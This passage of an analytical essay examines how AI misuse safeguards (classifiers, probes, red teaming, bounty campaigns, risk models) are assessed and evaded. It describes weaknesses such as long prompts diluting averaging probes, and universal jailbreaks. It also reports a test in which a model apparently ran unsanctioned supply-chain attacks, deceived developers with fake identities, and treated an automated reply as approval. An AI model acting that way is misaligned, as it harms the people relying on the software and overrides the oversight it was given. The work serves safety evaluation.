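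The argument assumes that an attacker needs dozens of queries over weeks or months, and that the attacker wants the kind of weapon that the classifiers target. The availability estimate is reassuring only if the first assumption holds. Over a 60-day project, an attacker would have a working jailbreak on six to twelve days. That would seriously hinder a novice who runs into new problems every day, but it would matter much less to someone who saves up questions and asks them all in an afternoon. Anthropic acknowledged that a short exchange might produce a plan that the attacker could then carry out without the model. It was unsure how likely that was, but believed that an attacker with weeks or months to spend was far more likely to benefit from sustained advice than from a short exchange. It therefore left short exchanges out of its main analysis for the time being, though it expected the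 safeguards to reduce that risk too. The assumption about sustained querying is the one to examine first, although outsiders would have to do so without the threat models that Anthropic withheld.

The tests support parts of the design. Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions to make about 10,000 test cases, and the classifiers blocked 99.7 per cent of them. A case counted as blocked if a classifier caught either the prompt or the answer, so the figure measures the input and output classifiers together, as a design review requires. However, the test cases came from only 25 underlying questions and used only techniques that Anthropic already knew.

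Anthropic also tested the claim that jailbreaks reduce the quality of a model's help. It asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had the guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The unguarded group did significantly better than the other two, which did not differ significantly. With only eight people per group, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic also cautions against assuming that all jailbreaks degrade the model this much.

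Anthropic assesses each route separately, although several depend on skilled jailbreakers reporting what they find. It considers private and black-market jailbreaks unlikely partly because bounty hunters, or people who post jailbreaks publicly, would probably find them too. The same people help Anthropic notice and repair public jailbreaks. If they stopped reporting, the estimates for all three routes would become too optimistic at once. As one of several conditions for keeping the argument valid, Anthropic planned to watch for signs that its bounty was too small.

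The published list of routes also omits contractor traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the blocking classifiers did not run on this traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. This was a failure of operation if the design required classifiers there, but a failure of design if nobody had identified contractors as a route. More thorough testing of the classifiers would not have exposed a design failure of this kind.

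Anthropic has since replaced the 2025 argument with the Risk Reports introduced by its rewritten policy. These appear every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026), and the August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages. The contents of one report still include the availability of universal jailbreaks and "other threat variants", but add a separate threat model for novel chemical and biological weapons. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, once doubted the value of the series but now credits it with disclosing alarming information that Anthropic could have withheld. The classifiers have also changed, and an October update from Anthropic mentions three generations of production classifiers in its account of bounty testing between April and September 2026. The 2025 figures are therefore not a reliable description of the safeguards now in service.

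### What a test with a layer switched off measures

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, a technical report on a test it ran before the model's release, with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. The Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. Sometimes Astra attacked simulated open-source software providers, which nobody had asked it to do. A supply-chain attack of this kind plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.

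Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When the Institute rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

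The 29.2 per cent figure describes Astra's trained behaviour under the test's instructions, without the classifiers that OpenAI designed to block this activity, so it is not the deployed model's rate on comparable tasks. Multiplying it by the share of attacks the classifiers miss would not reliably give the deployed rate either. If the classifiers stopped 95 per cent of attacks, the result would be about 1.5 per cent, but that 95 per cent would have to come from attacks like these. A long attack gives a classifier many chances to catch it, while a blocked model may try another method, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 1.5 per cent. Measuring it would require a test with the classifiers on.

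The Institute suspects that Astra sometimes behaved as it did because it had noticed signs of a simulation, which adds uncertainty to the test results. OpenAI says that in its own evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The Institute's and OpenAI's findings could both be correct, because they come from different tasks.

The result still helps a design reviewer because it indicates what might happen if the classifiers failed or did not run, and so how much the design relies on them. On this evidence, losing the classifiers would matter far more with Astra than with GPT-5.5. The test also exposed a weakness in designs that have the model ask a person before it takes a risky step, which adds nothing if no one makes a decision. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement.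 It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Testers remove safeguards to learn what a model could do if somebody got past them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also refers to outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. In a later test by the Institute, Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated, well-defended company network in every run they completed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models had no safeguards, the network had no security team to respond, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the Institute intended. The result is strong evidence that the models are dangerous without safeguards, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's safeguards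 would have stopped them.

A reviewer can learn more by testing the complete system first, then retesting it with one layer removed at a time. In an invented example, attackers succeed in 1 per cent of attempts against the complete system, 1.2 per cent without the input classifier and 20 per cent without the output classifier. The design document may list several layers, but nearly all the protection against these attackers comes from the output classifier.

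## How can a learned control be examined when its rules cannot be read?

If most of the protection comes from one classifier, an assessor will want to know how that classifier decides. This is easy for the payment software in the earlier example, because its code contains an instruction to hold any payment above $10,000 that lacks a second approval. The assessor can read the instruction and see, without running a test, that a payment of exactly $10,000 goes through with only one approval. A classifier trained to detect requests for exploits contains no such instruction, only millions or billions of weights, none of which stands for "exploit" or "hospital".

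The assessor can still inspect what went into making the classifier and read the ordinary code around it, which can also fail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic paid people to attack a prototype. The team traced one attack's apparent complete success to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged the answer.

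### From a written policy to a trained classifier

Anthropic builds its classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes questions for each category, then answers them. Anthropic filters out accidental refusals and multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. It adds attacks invented by another model and harmless material collected from contractors. Finally, it trains a language model on the labelled examples to score new ones.

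An assessor can compare the written policy with the control objective. Anthropic's published policy for Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers sorts requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Exploit development is "high-risk dual use", which the classifiers should block even though professional testers do it every day. The request about the hospital is therefore in scope, but fraud that involves no malware is not. The classifiers should also block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. Like the baseline in the ASL-3 standard, this threshold changes as competitors release new models, so a correct label may become wrong within months.

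The policy records what Anthropic intends, but the classifier's behavior depends on its training examples. The label on a synthetic example comes largely from the category that the model generating it was told to write for. If that model writes a harmless question for a restricted category, the classifier trains on a mislabeled example. An assessor can check for such errors by asking experts to relabel a sample without seeing the original labels.

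A high rate of agreement between the experts can be misleading, because some of it would occur by chance. Suppose two experts each call 10 per cent of a sample harmful. If they did so at random, they would still agree on 82 per cent of it (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so agreement of 92 per cent is only a little over halfway from chance to perfect. On the disputed examples, the classifier's recall depends on whose label the developer kept. Even expert labels may be wrong. Google DeepMind used cybersecurity specialists to label prompts for its Gemini safeguards, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, suspect that labelling errors explain some of their poor results.

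### Where to set the threshold

Someone also has to choose the score at which the system blocks a request. Suppose a developer tests one classifier on 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless requests at four thresholds, with these invented results.

| Block at a score of | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.02% | 300 | 20 |
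| 0.7 | 85% | 0.1% | 150 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 0.5% | 50 | 500 |
| 0.3 | 98% | 3% | 20 | 3,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 150 more harmful requests and blocks 80 more harmless ones. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 catches only 30 more harmful requests and blocks 2,500 more harmless ones.

The best threshold in the table depends on how much the developer minds each kind of error. When Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold, they weighted the false positive rate (ordinary prompts wrongly flagged) ten times as heavily as the miss rate (attacks not flagged). With those weights, the best threshold in the table is 0.5, where ten times the false positive rate plus the miss rate comes to 10 per cent. A developer that weighted the two rates equally would choose 0.3. An assessor can therefore learn a good deal by asking what weights the developer used and who approved them.

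For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests that it knew were probably harmless, and called the extra caution a safety margin. In August 2026 it rewrote the biology constitution, retrained the classifier and reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Either a better classifier or a higher threshold could produce that result. In the table, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removes 80 per cent of the wrongful blocks but triples the misses. Anthropic reported checking that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no recall figure. An assessor would need recall for the old and new versions on the same test set.

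### Anthropic's figures for 2025 and 2026

The 2025 classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested them on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques held out of the training data. The guarded model blocked 95 per cent of the attempts, compared with 14 per cent for refusal training alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. People had spent thousands of hours attacking an earlier prototype, but that system refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. Its resistance to attack therefore does not show that the version with the low refusal rate is equally resistant.

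Keeping techniques out of the training data is a sensible precaution, since a classifier may do much worse on variations it has not seen. An assessor would still have doubts about the 95 per cent figure, partly because all the attempts were aimed at the same ten questions. The team also set its thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its jailbreak dataset, within limits on false positives. If that dataset included the 5,681 attempts, the figure somewhat overstates the classifier's performance.

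*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs 3.5 per cent of the computing used by the previous generation's classifiers. A probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. About 5.5 per cent of traffic looks suspicious enough to go to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together, and the final score combines the probe's score with the classifier's. In a month-long background trial on real traffic, beginning in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests as ones to refuse.

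Cunningham and colleagues compare that 0.05 per cent refusal rate with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, which suggests a fall of almost seven-eighths. But when they rebuilt the older design for their own comparison, it refused 0.073 per cent of production traffic, which would make the fall about a third. Two intermediate designs refused under 0.04 per cent, but they cost more to run and testers found serious weaknesses in them more often. Anthropic has kept the two-stage arrangement. According to SC Media, Fable 5's cyber safeguards also use a probe to screen traffic and a classifier to make the final decision.

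### Long prompts and averaged scores

Google DeepMind's results are the closest 2026 comparison, but they concern cyber attacks instead of weapons and use a different measure. Anthropic's block rates depend on whether a harmful answer got out, while DeepMind's miss rates mostly depend on whether a monitor flagged the prompt, regardless of what Gemini would have answered. Kramár and colleagues tested several probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash and, for comparison, asked the same model to act as a classifier.

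| Error | Attention probe | Probe chosen for further tests | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short cybersecurity prompts flagged | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

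The attention probe, an existing design trained here only on short prompts, had an overall weighted error of 3.5 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for the chosen probe. Those two figures don't reveal that the attention probe missed nearly nine in ten attacks hidden in long prompts. Ordinary traffic counted for so much in the weighting that a very poor result on one kind of attack barely changed the total.

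An assessor should ask for similar breakdowns by language and topic. If a test set is 95 per cent English, overall recall can be 95 per cent even when recall is 97 per cent in English and only 57 per cent in other languages. Topic matters for false positives too, as Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in wrongful refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

The failure on long prompts also shows how much an assessor can predict from the readable part of a learned control. The simplest probe in the study multiplies each token's activations by learned weights to get a score, then averages the scores over the prompt:

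score = (1/n) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Suppose 100 harmful tokens score +4 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 300-token prompt, the average is about +0.7, so a threshold of zero catches the attack. In a 900,000-token prompt, the same 100 tokens leave the average at almost −1, so the attack is missed. The learned weights are opaque, but anyone can see this weakness in the averaging before testing. In the tests, the averaging probe missed 14 per cent of short attacks and 99 per cent of long ones.

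Relying on the highest-scoring tokens solves that problem but can cause false alarms on long prompts. One probe that relied on them missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82 per cent of ordinary long prompts, presumably because each extra token was another chance for a false alarm. The chosen probe averages scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. It missed 3 per cent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of the ordinary long prompts.

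### From synthetic prompts to real traffic

Recall measured on one mixture of attacks may not hold for another. The chosen probe missed 8.6 per cent of short attacks and 26.3 per cent of multi-turn attacks. On a test set with nine short attacks for every multi-turn one, its recall would be about 90 per cent. If real attackers reversed that ratio, the same probe at the same threshold would have a recall of about 75 per cent.

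Real attacks may also be unlike anything in the test set. Kramár and colleagues made their long attacks by inserting harmful requests into large collections of code, but real attackers have no reason to follow that format. When a language model writes both the training examples and the test prompts, similar phrasing in the two may make the test too easy.

False positives are easier to measure in deployment. Almost all real traffic is harmless, so the share of requests that a classifier flags is close to its false positive rate. Outsiders can also estimate this rate by sending harmless questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* did this with multiple-choice academic questions, but cautioned that Anthropic could retune the classifier at any time without changing the model.

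Nobody can measure recall this way, because that requires finding the harmful requests the classifier missed. If one request in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier catches 95 per cent of them, about one unflagged request in two million is harmful. A reviewer reading random conversations would probably never see one. Sampling just below the threshold, or from accounts banned for other reasons, would find more, but neither sample represents all the misses. A developer can therefore report a refusal rate from live traffic beside a recall figure from constructed prompts, and readers should not give the two equal weight.

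### What probes and interpretability add

Besides needing little compute, probes seem to make somewhat different mistakes from separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, a probe's scores were less closely correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone. This supports using both in a layered design, where the layers might otherwise miss the same attacks. The team chose the best weighting of the two on the test set itself, but a plain average worked almost as well.

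A probe learns a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless examples in its training data, so its score is not a direct view of what the model is doing. The pattern might reflect dangerous intent, or it might partly reflect the subject matter. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, as one would expect if subject matter played a part. Chance also affects what a probe learns. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points, and the one that scored best on the selection data often scored well below the best one on the final tests.

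Other interpretability research tries to break a model's activations into features that people can recognise, and some researchers have built classifiers from such features. An assessor who learned that a classifier responds strongly to the names of pathogens would know to test requests that never name one. But an explanation of why the classifier caught one request doesn't show what it will do with a request nobody has tried. Assessors can therefore use interpretability to decide what to test, but they cannot yet use it to certify that a classifier has no serious gap.

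### A precedent from banking

For decades, banks have relied on statistical models that few of their managers could follow in detail, for example to predict which borrowers will default. In 2011, US supervisors issued guidance on checking these models. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it in April 2026 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The guidance is also unenforceable and addressed to banks, so it is only a precedent for AI safeguards. The guidance divides validation into three parts.

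To assess conceptual soundness, the validator examines a model's design, assumptions, choice of data and developmental testing. The supervisors accept that examining a model's theory may be impractical and suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models instead. For a safeguard, the assessment would cover the constitution, the labels, the threshold weights and choices such as averaging over a prompt.

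Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. A bank that predicted defaults on 2 per cent of its loans can wait and count the actual defaults. The banking precedent fits AI safeguards worst here, because a developer seldom records a loss when a safeguard misses an exploit request. Tests with known answers therefore have to replace most of the outcome data, and they have all the limits of constructed prompts.

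Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or conditions change. A developer can copy this directly by rerunning a fixed test set and watching for sudden changes in the flag rate.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get things changed. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is finished, the supervisors suggest restricting the model's use in the meantime. Anthropic similarly launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and relaxed the classifier later.

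### Can testing ever be enough?

A sceptic could accept all these checks and still object that testing can never show a learned control to be sound. The possible inputs are practically endless, and a small change of wording can move a score across the threshold. Reading the payment code lets a reviewer reason about every payment above $10,000 at once, whereas testing a classifier shows only how it handles the requests that were tried.

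The usual reply is that assurance always comes in degrees. Auditors also test samples of payments, and even reasonable assurance leaves some risk of a wrong conclusion. The Federal Reserve warns that material risk can remain after rigorous validation. Sampling can also support quite strong claims. If an assessor draws 3,000 requests at random from a defined population of harmful requests and the classifier catches them all, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 of that population. A classifier that missed one in 1,000 would catch all 3,000 only about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05.

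This answers the objection for a stated population of requests with reliable labels, but not for attackers, who reword blocked requests instead of drawing them at random. A classifier that misses one request in 1,000 might stop nearly every careless user but delay a persistent one by only a few hours. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do little to reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Gomez and colleagues add that assurance about classifiers quickly becomes outdated as attack techniques improve. An assessor could reasonably sign a statement that recall was at least 95 per cent on a specified set of requests in a given month. To say anything useful about a determined attacker, the assessor would have to measure how much work it takes to get past the classifier.

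## How much effort does it take to defeat the safeguards?

Red teaming is the usual way to measure this effort. Skilled people or automated systems try to get harmful answers out of a model, and an assessor records what they got and how long it took. If the safeguards were running as specified during the test, a successful attack points to a weakness in their design. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the result depends on who attacked, what they could see, how long they kept trying and what the assessor counted as success.

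### Who attacks, and with what access

Developers test their safeguards using their own staff, hired specialists, members of the public who compete for bounties, and government testers. The testers' motivation matters as well as their skill. Clymer and colleagues point out that a tester who owns shares in the developer gains from a release and so has a reason not to try very hard. The imaginary developer in their safety case hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards who own no shares in the company. It pays them a bonus for raising the estimated risk and drops those who do much worse than the rest.

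Testers also need at least the resources of the attackers they stand in for. In the safety case, testers may word requests however they like, start with those that look easiest, and spend a cash budget. If the developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards, the testers get that too.

Some testers get far more access than an outsider would. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off selected safeguards so that the team could test individual parts. This access helps a small team find in weeks what many outsiders might take months to find, so an outsider of equal skill would probably need longer than the team did.

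### What to count

The easiest measure is the success rate, the share of a fixed set of requests that produce a harmful answer. Developers often publish the refusal rate instead, the share that the model refused. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these refusal rates on adversarial prompts, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for Astra.

| Type of prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
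|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% (96.9–99.5) |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) |

The test probably overstates the gap between the models. OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts to defeat its earlier models, so a low score for GPT-5.6 Sol is unsurprising. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes Astra's scores more convincing. The intervals account only for chance in the selection of prompts, not for new kinds of attack. OpenAI also ran this test without its production classifiers, so the rates measure only one layer of the safeguards.

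Results on a fixed set of requests depend heavily on who wrote them. SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards on, using its own BioTIER requests. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7 per cent of the harmless requests, up from 1 per cent. Even with safeguards on, Astra scored lower on SecureBio's requests than the model alone scored on OpenAI's biology prompts, presumably because the two organisations differ on which requests a model should refuse.

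A refusal rate also doesn't account for attackers who keep trying. OpenAI therefore reports a second score against attackers that adjust to the model's replies. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if no attempt gets unsafe help. If each attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the model would pass 98 per cent of the time against one attempt but only 36 per cent against 50 (0.98 to the power of 50). An attacker who learns from each refusal should succeed more often than this. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on its predecessors on this score too.

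For an attacker who needs weeks of help, the more relevant measure is the number of expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak. Hours alone do not measure the quality of the answers obtained, so testers also grade those answers against an unguarded model's. The grading rules affect the result. Clymer and colleagues let testers resubmit an answer without penalty, at most once every five minutes. Penalising wrong submissions would be more realistic, because a real novice loses time by acting on bad advice. Telling testers the correct answer in advance would make their task even easier than unpenalised resubmission does, and so give the most cautious estimate of the safeguards' strength.

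### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system, because a publicly known one worked. Doing the same on the later system required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

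Still, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers these jailbreaks extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. It is therefore more useful for an assessor to ask how long a safeguard of this kind takes to defeat than whether it can be defeated.

The improvement was also uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks defeated some recent systems, and a system that resisted biological requests for hours was often much easier to break on other subjects. AISI saw little progress on models with published weights. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into its defences.

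The fortyfold figure compares only two systems on one subject, so it doesn't establish a trend. The newest public figure isn't directly comparable because it concerns a different subject, cyber misuse. By May 2026 AISI's team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI has often found cyber misuse easier to unlock than biology, so six hours may be a good result for the safeguards. Better attack tools can also reduce the expert hours needed when the safeguards haven't changed. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A figure in hours therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the expert had.

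Developers now also report computing time. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by an Nvidia A100 chip or its equivalent) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It estimates 200,000 for Astra, but this covers only one measured portion of the work, and OpenAI says its attackers have become more efficient, so the lower figure does not show that OpenAI tested Astra less. Both figures measure OpenAI's search effort. A measure of how hard the safeguards are to defeat would need the number of jailbreaks found per thousand GPU-hours. The Astra searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development, and OpenAI put mitigations in place for them.

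### Anthropic's bounty campaigns

Anthropic has published more than most developers about the people who attacked its classifiers. In the first campaign, 405 invited testers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours attacking the early prototype mentioned above, which refused too much ordinary traffic to be usable. None found a universal jailbreak that got answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's on most of the target questions.

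Anthropic then ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. After they had answered seven questions, the last one took at least three more hours of active work. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader. A real attacker has no grader to identify wrong answers, so the same jailbreak would probably be harder to use outside the contest.

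The 50-hour average covers only the four people who finished, not those who gave up, so the typical skilled attacker would presumably need longer. But if anyone can copy a jailbreak, the fastest attacker matters more than the typical one, and the fastest took about 33 hours.

On seven of the eight questions, answers obtained through jailbreaks scored between 59 and 75 per cent of the unguarded model's average. On the eighth, they scored slightly higher than the unguarded model. Anthropic treats the lower scores as evidence that jailbreaks often make a model less useful, but also notes that contestants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark. Someone building a weapon would have a reason to keep trying for better answers. AISI found that its own jailbreaks reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that assessors should not rely on degraded answers as a layer of defence.

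Neither campaign tested the classifiers that Anthropic later deployed with Claude Opus 4. Those classifiers were smaller and were meant to wrongly block fewer requests, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. To check, it tested them on a fixed set of the stronger attacks from its bounty testing. They blocked 98.3 per cent of the attacks, compared with 93.1 per cent for the older system, which had withstood thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. This is reassuring about old attacks, but nobody in that test was adapting their attacks to the new classifiers.

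### What a failed attack supports

By the sampling arithmetic in the last section, if none of n randomly sampled attacks succeeds, the safeguards' failure rate against that population of attacks is below about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. With no successes in 300 attacks, for example, the rate is below about 1 per cent.

The limit does not hold for an adversary who adapts, because each refusal helps that person choose the next attempt. A weakness that affects one attack in a million would almost never appear in a random sample of 300, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it on every request, raising the failure rate for that attacker to close to 100 per cent.

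The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's first campaign, under the generous assumption that universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate per hour of effort. No success in 3,000 hours puts the rate below about one per 1,000 hours. That result is still compatible with about ten jailbreaks in the week after launch, if 10,000 hobbyists each spent an hour on the model and the rate was just under that limit.

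The assumption that success comes at a constant rate is doubtful. Spread over 405 people, 3,000 hours is a little more than seven hours each, while the fastest finisher of the public challenge needed 33 hours. The two contests used different classifiers, and some of the invited testers surely worked much longer than average. Still, if success usually comes only after 30 hours of learning how a system reacts, Anthropic learned very little about persistent attackers from most of those 3,000 hours.

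A null result also depends on the definition of success. Four private firms attacked Astra's safeguards before release and were told which stage had blocked each attempt. OpenAI reports that they found no jailbreak that met its criteria. The criteria are how much blocked behaviour a jailbreak opens up and how much of the model's ability survives, which for cyber is measured by its score on an exploit-writing benchmark. A jailbreak that produced one useful fragment might therefore not have counted. OpenAI's account of this testing doesn't include the number of testers or the hours they spent, so a reader cannot work out even the generous kind of limit above. An assessor could make such a result more informative by also giving the testers a deliberately weakened version of the system. If they fail to break that too, their failure against the real one is only weak evidence that its safeguards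 work.

### From hours to expected deaths

Knowing that it took seven hours to defeat a model's safeguards is not enough to tell whether the model is safe enough to release. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute's May 2025 summary of the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, describes a method for converting the effort that red teamers need into an estimate of harm. The developer can then compare that estimate with a threshold.

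The estimate starts with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of a weapons project. Each red teamer works through them, and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. Account bans would interrupt testing, so the system only notifies testers when it would have banned them, and the developer adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The developer then combines the red teamers' curves and extrapolates them beyond the length of the test. The result is E(r), the total time a novice would lose to the safeguards while getting r requests answered.

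Experts next estimate how many novices attempt the project each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success would do, and how the chance of success grows with time, both without AI and with an unguarded model. They also estimate Q, the number of useful requests a novice makes per day. Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards they take r/Q + E(r) days. The model assumes that the novice then has the same chance of success as before, only later:

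p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Expected harm follows as before from the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success, which is now an average over all the novices, given how long each persists. (The paper's printed formula for the no-AI case uses the unguarded model's chance of success, apparently by mistake.)

In the earlier example, with ten attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, suppose a novice could make two useful requests a day without safeguards but loses a day to them for each request. Sixty requests then take 90 days instead of 30, which is three times as long. All these figures are invented.

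| Novice gives up after | Novices a year | Success without AI | Success with unguarded model | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6 | 0 | 3 in 1,000 | 0 |
| 90 days | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 270 days | 1 | 7 in 1,000 | 52 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 |
| **Expected deaths** | | **10** | **100** | **19** |

The novice facing safeguards gets as far in 270 days as one without them would in 90, so the last column repeats figures from one row up in the previous column. The safeguarded model adds nine deaths a year, just under the threshold of ten.

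A universal jailbreak changes the result because the attacker only has to develop it once. Suppose the red team finds that a novice would need 20 days to develop one and would lose no time after that. The most persistent novice would still have 250 productive days. Interpolating between the rows of the table gives about 70 expected deaths, so the model adds 60, six times the threshold. If the jailbreak took only one day, the total would barely fall from 100. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours may take a novice many days, but under these assumptions no plausible one-off delay would greatly hinder someone who persists for nine months.

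In that case, protecting the public depends on the developer fixing each jailbreak soon after it appears, so that the attacker has to keep finding new ones. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from its red teaming by training a classifier on variations of the earlier attacks. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Building the new classifier took less than an hour, although putting one into service could take days. On a set of difficult biology questions, the share that the classifier wrongly flagged rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent.

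Clymer and colleagues set rules for acting on the risk estimate. The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It then keeps the red team working throughout deployment, including on jailbreaks that members of the public post online. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example figures, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to use the model's help. The one-month limit is arbitrary, and a developer would have to show that it can act that fast.

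### Is the estimate worth having?

Most of the inputs are expert judgement, though capability tests inform the estimates for the unguarded model. Only the evasion time comes from attacking the safeguards, and even then someone has to extend the curves and guess at illegal ways round a ban. In the example, assuming 20 attempts a year instead of ten would double the added deaths from nine to 18 and turn a pass into a clear failure.

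Clymer and colleagues accept that their model is a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than having none. Anthropic took the opposite view in 2025 when it declined to put a number on the risk. The model is more persuasive as a way to compare safeguards than as a test of whether they are good enough. Whatever the true number of attempts, it supports the conclusion that a delay on every request reduces risk more than the same delay imposed once. But passing the threshold by one death a year is almost no evidence that the safeguards are adequate. Choosing pessimistic values throughout would make a pass more credible, but Clymer and colleagues warn that it could also raise false alarms and burden developers for no benefit. They leave that problem to future work.

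The paper acknowledges that some of the model's assumptions are false, but maintains that a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that attempts are independent, which is false when a single posted jailbreak helps every novice at once. Searching for public jailbreaks during deployment is a reasonable way to address this. Another assumption is that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Novices might instead look up the blocked answers elsewhere and use the AI model only for what it still provides, in which case the safeguards would delay them less than estimated. Letting red teamers start with the easiest requests corrects for some of this, but not for help from other sources.

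The method works badly when a handful of answers is enough to do harm or the damage follows within days, because a month's grace is then useless. The paper leaves such cases open. The safety case therefore suits a slow biological project better than the hospital exploit, which a user might obtain in one evening.

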